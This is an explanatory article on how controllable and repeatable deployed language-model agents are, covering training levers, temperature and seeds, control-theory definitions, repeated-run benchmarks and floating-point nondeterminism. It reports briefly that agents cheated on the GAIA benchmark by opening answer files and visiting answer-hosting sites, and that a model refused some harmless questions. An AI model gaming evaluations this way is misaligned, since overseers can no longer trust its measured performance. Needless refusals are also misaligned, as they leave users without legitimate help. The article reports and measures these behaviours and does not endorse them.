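# Controllability of deployed language-model agents: how far training data, annotation, seeds and filters make behaviour repeatable

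## What can a developer control in a deployed agent?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools in a loop. The model writes an instruction to a tool, the tool returns a result, and the model reads the result before writing again. Companies use such agents to answer customers, modify code and manage databases. An agent's behaviour, which developers seldom write out as rules, depends on the text the model learned from, the examples that human annotators supplied, random numbers in training and in use, and checks that other software makes before and after the model runs. A lever is any such factor that a developer can set and that changes what the deployed agent does.

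Controllability is how closely a developer can make an agent's behaviour match a chosen target. Repeatability is how closely the agent repeats its own behaviour when run again under the same conditions. An agent can be high in one and low in the other.

### One request, sent twice

For example, a customer might tell an online shop that a lamp arrived cracked and ask for a refund. The shop's agent can look up the order, read the returns policy, issue a refund, email the customer or pass the case to a member of staff. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent and a tool that hands a ticket to a human among its examples. The shop then sends the agent the identical message again.

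Each run follows the cycle that OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for the company's coding agent. Software around the model combines the instructions and the customer's message into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. If the model's response calls a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call the model stateless because it keeps nothing between queries. Whatever the agent "remembers" is text that the software has put back in the prompt.

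The interface state is everything the agent can observe at one moment in the software it is using, such as the order page or a tool's reply. This is only part of what the model reads. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) count the whole history of observations and actions as the agent's state, so two runs can reach the same order page in different states. The shop also has to reset its database between runs, because if the first refund is still on record, the second run faces a different situation and should go differently.

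### How the model picks its next words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(score / T) ÷ sum of exp(score / T) over the whole vocabulary

T is the temperature. Software then picks one token by a weighted random draw and appends it to the text, and the model computes the next set of scores. The sampling seed is the number that starts these random draws.

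Suppose the refund agent is choosing between "refund", "escalate" and "deny", whose scores are 2, 1 and 0 (invented numbers, with the rest of the vocabulary left out). At temperature 1, the probabilities are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. At temperature 0.5, they are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. Two independent runs would then make the same choice about 51 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 77 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5. But an agent makes many choices, and if it makes five in a row, each with a 77 per cent chance of matching, all five match in roughly a quarter of pairs of runs.

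At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most probable token, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025), but rounding in the arithmetic and differences between machines can still change the answer. Even if the model always chose its top token, the agent could behave differently from run to run. Abichandani and colleagues point out that a small difference in a tool's reply is enough to make two runs diverge.

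*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a deployed agent as a set of nested loops. Each exchange with the outside world contains a whole reply, each reply takes one pass through the model per token, and each pass runs through all the model's layers. Each sampled token becomes part of the text that every later step reads, so a small difference early in the run can grow.

### Where the probabilities come from

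Training determines the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that the model gives a high probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by midtraining on 100 billion tokens and then a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for a phase between pretraining and the final stages, in which the model trains on more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and worked instructions, mixed with some general text.

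Fine-tuning, or post-training, is the last stage of training and uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a figure of 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than one per cent of the pretraining count. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the steps for a smaller related model, OLMo 2 1B. The model first imitates sample replies, then learns from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one, and finally is rewarded when a checking program accepts its answer. Human annotators contribute mostly to the sample replies and the preferences, although other models now produce some of both.

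The training seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In the OLMo 2 run, seed 42 fixed the order of 576 files. Another seed with the same files would have produced somewhat different weights, and so different output probabilities. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and the developer can adjust only the parts of the agent outside the model.

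### Where each lever acts

| Lever | Acts on | Effect on the refund request |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Probabilities | Text about shops and complaints makes a refund a more or less likely response |
| Annotations | Probabilities | Sample replies from staff raise the chance that the agent checks the order before it pays |
| Training seed | Probabilities | Retraining on the same data shifts the balance between refund and refusal |
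| Prompt and temperature | Probabilities, at run time | A stricter policy text moves the balance; a lower temperature sharpens it |
| Sampling seed | The draw | Settles the choice where both refund and refusal are possible |
| Serving software | The draw | Small numerical differences tip a near-tie |
| Filter | What enters or leaves the model | Stops a refund above a limit, or strips a card number from the message |

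These categories overlap slightly. Raising the probability of a refund to 99 per cent also makes the agent repeatable, since two runs will then agree about 98 per cent of the time whatever their seeds. Fixing the sampling seed can make the agent repeat a draw, but it doesn't make a refund more likely, so if that draw was a refusal, the agent will keep refusing. A filter can make the results agree even when the runs differ. With a hard limit on payouts, one run may attempt a refund above the limit and another may not, but the customer receives no money in either case.

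Amo Alonso and Pavone doubt that training gives developers much control over a deployed agent, because retraining is expensive, small later changes to the weights can undo it, and no training set can cover every customer, task and setting the agent will meet. They prefer to correct the model while it runs. In one method they describe, a linear sensor measures a feature such as sentiment from the model's internal activations. If the reading leaves a permitted band, and only then, a controller adds the smallest correction that brings it back. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced negativity and kept the text natural. However, tone is easier to detect than whether a refund is justified, and part of the article is a plan for future work.

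### Four grades of sameness

Whether the shop's two runs were "the same" depends on what one compares.

The strictest grade of repeatability is text that matches character for character. The next strictest is the same decision in different words. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measure agreement on both the raw output and the answer extracted from it. Open-ended actions have no single letter or number to extract, so Abichandani and colleagues use a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The distance between two actions is 0 if each follows from the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 in all other cases. "I have refunded you" and "your money is on its way" would probably count as the same decision.

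Two runs have the same trajectory if they have the same sequence of actions and observations throughout. Whether two actions count as the same can be unclear, because a tool call has both a name and arguments. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but varied considerably in the arguments they passed. In those tests, the variation in arguments had no significant link to success. It would be unwise to rely on that finding for a refund agent, because its arguments include the amount of money as well as the wording of internal notes.

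The loosest grade of repeatability requires only the same outcome. In a refund example from *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the agent sometimes completes three types of action and sometimes only refunds the customer. Customers get their money either way, but an auditor would find two different procedures. For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate outcome from trajectory. They also measure whether cost and running time stay steady, and allow that a fixed trajectory may be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

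If two runs produce identical text at every step and receive identical replies from the tools, they also meet the other three grades of repeatability, whereas a matching outcome alone doesn't establish any of the other three.

### Repeatable but wrong, steerable but erratic

An agent's behaviour can be repeatable and still wrong. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that fails the same way every time as "perfectly consistent and entirely unreliable". An example would be an agent that refuses every customer with a cracked lamp because it misreads one clause of the returns policy.

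An agent can behave repeatably and still be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. On 5.5 to 10 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took nearly the same steps each time and its usual answer was wrong. These cases made up 61 per cent of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, against 25 per cent for Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B. The figures are somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected some correct answers over spelling ("Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul"). Such rejections accounted for about 30 per cent of the apparent cases among the hard questions, but the pattern remains after correction. It also explains why a majority vote over three runs added at most two percentage points, since the runs make the same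 wrong step early and don't recover from it.

In the opposite case, suppose the shop rewrites its policy prompt and the share of refunds on borderline requests rises from 30 to 70 per cent, as intended. If each decision is an independent draw at those odds, a customer who asks twice still gets the same answer only 58 per cent of the time, as before the change. An average success rate does not show this inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails at random equally often.

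How well a developer can steer an agent also depends on how specific the target is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set targets at three levels of detail, which were a broad aim (express autonomy), a manner of expressing it, and an exact marker (use the word "self-authored"). They scored the results from 0 to 4 for hitting the target while still following instructions and writing fluently. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, three methods that adjust the model's activations scored 1.67, 2.76 and 2.94 on the broad aims, but 0.05, 0.07 and 1.72 on the exact markers. Plain prompting scored near 3 at every level. For the shop, a method that achieves a broad target such as "be generous" may not achieve a specific one such as "offer store credit before cash".

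### Controllability as control theory defines it

Control theory, the engineering mathematics behind autopilots and power grids, has a stricter notion of controllability, and since 2023 several groups have tried to apply it to language models. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a system whose state is the text in its context window. The model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads it to that sentence almost surely in finitely many steps. The paper counts a sentence as meaningful if someone could plausibly have written it on the internet. Its condition for a chatbot, where the user keeps adding text, is stricter still, because the user must be able to bring about any desired ending from any context in the conversation.

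They concluded that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings. Both the developer and a skilled adversary can therefore steer it, so the paper argues for safeguards that keep the model away from bad states. The conclusion assumes that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings in an effectively reversible way. They gave reasons for this assumption but only limited experiments, so the result shows what would follow if the assumption were true.

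*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test controllability on an actual model. The tester chooses a set of allowed inputs, a measure of the output (such as its length, or whether a number is even) and a collection of opening contexts. The reachable set for one opening contains every output value that some sequence of allowed inputs can produce from there. The system is controllable on a range of values if all of them are reachable from every opening. Because one unusual opening could make the system fail this test, the method also allows a tolerance, so that a value stays in the controllable set if it is reachable from at least, for example, 90 per cent of openings.

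The test needs no access to the model's internals, only enough samples. If the output has N possible values and the tester ignores any that turn up with probability below p, then

m ≥ max(N, log(δ / N) / log(1 − p))

runs from one opening will find all the remaining values with probability at least 1 − δ. A similar bound gives the number of openings. For a yes-or-no output, a p of 5 per cent, a 10 per cent tolerance on openings, a 5 per cent error margin and 95 per cent confidence overall, 64 openings with 167 runs each are enough. That makes 10,688 conversations, which is cheap for a small chatbot and a considerable bill for an agent that works for minutes on each request.

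In one task, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for an even or an odd number. They gave each model five examples and up to five turns of dialogue, always taking the most probable token. Qwen3-4B passed completely, while Gemma3-4B did not cover the full range. SmolLM3-3B did not count as controllable, even though its average accuracy was high.

A model can be accurate on average and still not be fully controllable, because the average pools results across openings and requests. Suppose a model follows every request from 85 of 100 openings and answers with an even number from the other 15, whatever the user asks. If half the requests are for even numbers, its accuracy is 92.5 per cent. But odd numbers are reachable from only 85 per cent of openings, which is below the 90 per cent bar, so they are excluded from the controllable set. A refund agent could have the same fault, with a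 good average but a minority of conversations in which no permitted instruction gets it to refuse. Removing the randomness would not help, since the models in this test were already not drawing at random.

The formal definition is also lenient because it requires only that the model can reach a value, not that it produces that value when the user requests it. In the same study, two image generators asked for pictures at a given colour saturation covered the whole range, but the saturation they produced had a correlation below 0.1 with the request. An agent that tossed a coin between refund and refusal would also pass, because both results turn up from every opening. Cheng and colleagues therefore report separately how closely outputs track requests. When they asked Qwen models of different sizes for text of a given formality, the larger models had a wider controllable range, but the 14-billion-parameter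 model still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random output would miss by a third.

All of these models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial agents in late 2026, and the tasks were much simpler than handling a refund. The guarantees also hold only for the inputs, the measure and the openings that the tester chose. Agents are harder still to control because, as Amo Alonso and Pavone note of the outermost loop, the person steering can insert text and observe actions but cannot read or set the state of the world that the agent interacts with. If a shop had certified its refund agent on typed complaints, the certificate would not cover the same agent once its order database began returning records in a new format.

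## How repeatable are agents when nothing is changed?

Researchers measure repeatability by giving an agent the same task several times, restoring its files or database between attempts, and comparing the runs. Most studies start by comparing whether each run succeeded or failed, which is the loosest comparison, because a program can check that without anyone reading the transcripts. Some also compare the agent's actions.

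### Counting successes

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Its success rate on that task is p = c/n. Researchers call the average of this rate over all tasks pass@1, because it estimates the chance that a single run succeeds. For a batch of k runs, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, estimate both from the recorded runs:

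pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so C(c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. pass@k is useful when somebody can check the results and keep a good one, as a programmer can with a test suite. The online shop needs pass^k because each customer with a cracked lamp gets only one run.

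Outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, ignores whether the runs are right and records only whether they agree:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task's outcome consistency is 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. For a task with success rate p, this score is (2p − 1)². Two independent runs end the same way with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + (2p − 1)²)/2. An agent with an outcome consistency of 0.80 therefore gets matching results from two runs about 90 per cent of the time.

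Here is an invented example, in which the shop runs its agent ten times on each of three tasks:

| Task | Successes in 10 runs | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a cracked lamp | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change a delivery address | 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Split a refund between two cards | 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
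| Average | | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The same 23 successes in 30 runs give a nearly perfect pass@3 but a mediocre pass^3 of 0.52. Cubing the average success rate gives 0.45, which is too low because one task never fails and all the failures are on the other two.

This effect can be large. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results for OpenAI's older GPT-4o on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 61 per cent of single runs, but eight times out of eight only about 25 per cent of the time. If it had had the same 61 per cent chance on every task, the figure for eight runs would have been 2 per cent, so the successes must have been concentrated in tasks that it almost always completed.

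An agent can fail consistently, so outcome consistency means little without the success rate. The consistency score is also too high on average when there are few runs. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, the score should be 0, but its expected value over n runs is 1/n, or 0.2 for five runs.

### Accuracy has risen faster than consistency

Rabanser and colleagues publish their current results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that covers 15 agents on two benchmarks. One is the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer who wants, for example, to change a booking. The agent has to follow the airline's policy and call the booking tools. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known problems in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, so the main results use the other 26. The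 other benchmark, GAIA, consists of questions with one checkable answer that take several steps to solve, often with web searches and files.

The tracker's overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- Consistency combines outcome consistency with the similarity of the agent's actions and of its resource use across runs.
- Robustness is the accuracy that remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions, divided by normal accuracy.
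- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

The tracker reports safety separately, because averaging it with the rest could hide a rare but severe failure.

One measure of action consistency compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and another compares the order of the actions. Resource consistency is exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of a quantity such as cost or running time, divided by its mean. A score of 0.84 corresponds to a typical variation of about 17 per cent.

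The five most accurate agents on the tracker average 77 per cent accuracy and 0.79 for consistency, compared with 33 per cent and 0.73 for the five least accurate. Accuracy more than doubles between the two groups, but consistency barely rises. The same pattern appears when newer models replace older ones, though less uniformly. The figures below come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for Google's models, its *Provider* page.

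| Benchmark | Older and newer model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Similarity in order of actions | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | 60.3 → 79.5% | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.81 → 0.89 |
| τ-bench airline | Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 71.8 → 82.1% | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| τ-bench airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | 59.0 → 80.8% | 0.73 → 0.86 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.86 |
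| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 52.5 → 76.2% | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.82 |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | 46.7 → 79.2% | 0.73 → 0.84 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.74 → 0.84 |

GPT-5.5 gained 19 points of accuracy over GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks but only 0.03 in outcome consistency. The Gemini models gained more in outcome consistency, reaching the same result more often, but in three of the four comparisons the order of their actions varied more between runs than it had in the older models. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task.

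The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the overall score is built. Robustness already lies between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, so a third of the score has little room to rise. Predictability tends to improve when an agent that always sounds confident becomes more accurate. Consistency is the cleaner comparison, but it can stay the same even when an agent improves greatly, because repeated failure can score as high as repeated success. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7 per cent, fails so regularly that its outcome consistency is 0.80, close to that of agents with nearly five times its accuracy.

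The preprint of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used a wrong formula for outcome consistency, which affects any comparison with the figures here. The formula divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), the variance expected at success rate p, and subtracted the ratio from 1. It used the variance estimator meant for inferring a wider population from a sample, which multiplies the observed variance by n/(n − 1) for n runs. The ratio was therefore above 1 on any task with mixed results, which made the score negative, and the software raised it to 0. As a result, nine successes in ten runs scored the same as five. In the shop example, the three tasks would have scored 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.33 instead of 0.45.

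Four outside readers independently noticed the mistake. The corrected version, which simplifies to (2p − 1)², divides the observed variance by 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have.

The Princeton group also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. An agent that looks up the answer every time would appear very consistent. The group fixed all three problems before producing the current scores. In those scores, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

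### The same tools with different arguments

Success and failure say little about what an agent did on the way. Yagubyan therefore defines two measures for tool calls. Tool-sequence similarity compares the names of the tools in two runs:

tool-sequence similarity = 1 − (edits / length of the longer list)

The number of edits is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other. If one run of the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy and pays, while another looks up the order and pays, the lists differ by one edit and the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The tracker's measure of order uses the same formula.

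Argument consistency compares the values that two runs pass to their tools at the same step:

argument consistency = values found in both calls / values found in either call

The measure does not distinguish a harmless rewording from an expensive mistake. Suppose both runs pay 40 dollars on the same order, but one attaches the note "cracked lamp" and the other "arrived damaged". The calls contain four distinct values and share two, the order and the amount, so they score 0.5. They would also score 0.5 if the notes matched and the amounts were 40 and 400 dollars.

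Yagubyan gave 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same reply to the same call, so the differences came from the models. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. The closing messages to the user matched word for word less than 5 per cent of the time, so Yagubyan advises developers to write tests that check tool calls and ignore wording.

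Some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 arises because argument consistency compares the runs by step position. In the shop's two runs, the second step is "read policy" in one and "pay" in the other, so that step scores zero even though both runs pay the same amount. Yagubyan acknowledges that one skipped call can lower the argument score for every step after it.

Vague requests made the agents less repeatable. On four deliberately open tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", argument consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the other tasks, and tool-sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Yagubyan concludes that writing clearer instructions improves consistency more than switching models does. Clearer instructions do seem to help, and developers can change them easily, but the comparison with switching models is less well supported. Argument consistency ranged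 from 0.57 for GPT-4o to 0.81 for GPT-4.1-mini, a wider gap than the one between vague and clear tasks. The differences between models were not statistically significant, but 19 tasks may be too few to detect them.

Variation in tool sequences also predicted failure better than variation in arguments did. When the similarity between an agent's tool sequences was at least 0.90, 90.2 per cent of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2 per cent when it was lower. Argument consistency had almost no correlation with correctness (0.12). This makes sense for search phrases and message wording, where many versions work equally well.

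However, the scoring rules contributed to this result. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so a run that skipped one usually scored lower on both similarity and correctness. The rules for arguments were looser, and on at least one of the vague tasks any call to the right tool was accepted, whatever its arguments.

Sixty per cent of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two tool calls. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could compare those two calls with a reference run and flag any mismatch for review. This check would take little compute, but the tasks were short. Even the hard ones averaged only three calls, so the first two made up most of the run.

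### One coding benchmark, ten times over

Bjarnason and colleagues studied much longer runs, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which the agent edits code and automated tests decide whether the fix works. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the software that runs the loop around the model) and two temperatures, and tested each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

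Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for coding, averaged 31.4 per cent with one scaffold at temperature 1, but individual runs ranged from 28.8 to 32.4. Many papers and product announcements report improvements of two or three points from one run each, and differences of that size can appear between two runs of an unchanged agent.

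At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview's scores still ranged from 18.2 to 21.4 per cent, and for some combinations the spread increased. The remaining differences start with the arithmetic and batching of the software that serves the model, which the next section explains. DeepSWE-preview's average also fell by 11 points, while the larger Devstral-2's barely changed (63.5 per cent at its usual temperature of 0.2 and 63.8 at zero). A developer therefore can't assume that temperature zero will make an agent more repeatable or leave its average score intact.

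The benchmark total also makes agents look steadier than they are, because a problem solved only in the first run offsets one solved only in the second. The difference between pass@k and pass^k is the chance that k runs of a task include both successes and failures. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 of 52.9 per cent and a pass^5 of 15.5 per cent. On average, five runs therefore disagreed on about 37 per cent of the problems, although the total score moved by only a few points. Devstral-2 had a pass@5 of 76.2 per cent and a pass^5 of 49.1 per cent, so its runs disagreed on about 27 per cent.

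A developer who compares two versions of an agent has to separate a real gain from this noise. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the tasks on which the two versions disagree. If the new version solves b tasks that the old one failed, and fails c tasks that the old one solved, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If neither version were better, a value above 3.84 would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the new version gains 40 tasks and loses 20. The statistic is 400/60, or 6.7, which is good evidence of improvement. If it gains 70 and loses 50, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but the statistic is 400/120, or 3.3, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. The less repeatable the agents are, the larger a gain must be to be detected from one run of each version.

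McNemar's test does not measure repeatability. If a developer runs one agent twice and 60 tasks change from pass to fail and another 60 from fail to pass, the statistic is zero even though the runs disagree on 120 tasks.

### How small differences grow

Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, runs still diverged at temperature zero, but later, at a median of token 56 compared with token 5 at temperature 1. Across the models they examined, runs diverged within about the first one per cent of the trajectory.

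One of their examples shows how a change in wording can change the result. Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one planned to search for the class, and the other planned to check the Django source code. The first run guessed which file held the class and searched only there. The second searched the whole directory and so read more of the surrounding code. The first run then put the method in the wrong place, which broke the file, while the second solved the problem.

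The example does not prove that the wording caused the failure, since the first run might have recovered. Measuring how much an early split matters would require restarting the agent many times from each side of the split and comparing success rates. The study's figures suggest that many differences do not affect the outcome. Devstral-2 solved 49.1 per cent of problems in all five runs and failed 23.8 per cent in all five, so the runs had the same outcome on about 73 per cent of problems even though their texts diverged almost immediately.

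On longer tasks, a difference between runs has more chances to affect the outcome. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. With the standard scaffold, average success on a single try was 76.3 per cent on the shortest tasks, 59.8 and 50.5 per cent on the next two groups, and 52.1 per cent on the longest. Three runs cannot all succeed more often than one does, so average pass^3 on the longest tasks can be at most 52.1 per cent with that scaffold.

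The number of steps in a task seems to matter more than the time a person would need for it. In software work, the agents' partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25.

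A model's results on short tasks did not reliably predict its results on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9 per cent, but fell to 66.7 per cent on the longest, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 92.9 to 79.8 per cent. Many of GLM-4.5 Air's failures came early, and the share of its runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1 to 25 per cent.

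Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if each step failed independently. They calculate the expected success rate on a task four times as long by raising the short-task rate to the fourth power. For the model Qwen3 30B this predicts 33 per cent, and the observed rate was 22 per cent. They attribute the gap to errors clustering, because a confused agent stays confused. But if every step has to go right, clustering should make the drop smaller, since it puts the same number of errors into fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. A simpler explanation is that the individual steps of long tasks are harder.

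Their "variance amplification factor" measures how much success rates vary from task to task, not from run to run, so it does not show whether an agent becomes less repeatable on long tasks, although its name suggests that it does. They found high values for the best models, but much of this result follows from the average success rates alone. When a model drops from 93 to 83 per cent success, the variance of its pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), more than doubles even if every task always ends the same way.

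Khanal and colleagues also tested a scaffold that let the agent save notes and added them to every later prompt. The scaffold helped none of the ten models on the longer tasks, and it cut Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score from 0.85 to 0.71. They attribute the loss to the steps and context space the notes used up.

### Newer models on easy questions

All of these agents ran on models released before August 2026. For newer models, repeated-run results come from single questions instead of agent tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and each family tests one skill with different names, details or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools, at its provider's default settings.

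Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate the chances that a model is right on one try, on four out of four tries at the same question, and on four out of four tries at every member of a family, which takes 16 correct answers. The fourth column below shows the chance that four tries at one question give a mixture of right and wrong answers, which is pass@4 minus pass^4.

| Model | Right on one try | Right four times out of four | Mixed results in four tries | All 16 answers right |
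|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 2.3% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 6.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 24.5% | 25.6% |

When nothing changes between tries, the best of these models are very repeatable. Over four tries at each question, GPT-6.2 Astra gave mixed results on 0.4 per cent of questions and was wrong every time on about 2 per cent, so most of its errors were repeatable. Small, cheap models such as GPT-6 Luna varied a great deal, so a company that picks one to save money on a simple task may lose repeatability as well as accuracy.

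The figures in the last column are lower mainly because small error rates add up over 16 answers. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on all 16. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

How long a model reasons before it answers can affect its repeatability. With reasoning effort set to low, GPT-6.2 Astra gave mixed results on 7.2 per cent of questions instead of 0.4 per cent. Its average accuracy on one try fell by only 2.9 points, so a developer who looked at accuracy alone would have missed most of the change. Gemini 4 Neon was about equally repeatable at both settings, so developers have to test the effect of reasoning effort on the model they use.

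These error rates are probably higher than the same models would show on everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, whereas a refund agent working from typed messages would seldom have to read one. Claude Opus 5.5 or its provider's safety filter also refused to answer 1.6 per cent of the time, though the questions were harmless, and these refusals alone lowered the model's score for 16 correct answers by 4.4 points.

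A single question is also an easier test of repeatability than an agent task. In Kelly and colleagues' test, every try started from exactly the same text, whereas an agent's runs soon have different histories. The scores for whole families of questions, in which the wording and details change but the skill stays the same, may therefore be a better guide to how these models would behave over a long run.

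## Why does a fixed model answer the same prompt differently at temperature zero?

On most servers, a fixed model at temperature zero doesn't always give the same reply to the same prompt, although in theory it should. The server computes each token's score by adding rounded numbers, and the order of the additions depends on how many other requests it is handling. A different order changes the scores slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores highest, and every later token then follows from a different text.

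### Rounded sums depend on their order

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it first gets 1004, which rounds to 1000. The other two 4s are lost the same way, so the total is 1000. If the machine adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 1000 and the second gives 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact answer is 1012.

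Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three decimal digits of precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 as well. In the 32-bit format FP32, which has about seven decimal digits of precision, both orders give the same answer. Rounding errors still occur in FP32, but they are about 65,000 times smaller.

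### How other people's requests change the order

A model server runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which each contain many small processors working in parallel. To use them fully, the server groups requests from different users into a batch and computes the next token for every request at the same time. The batch changes constantly as requests arrive and finish.

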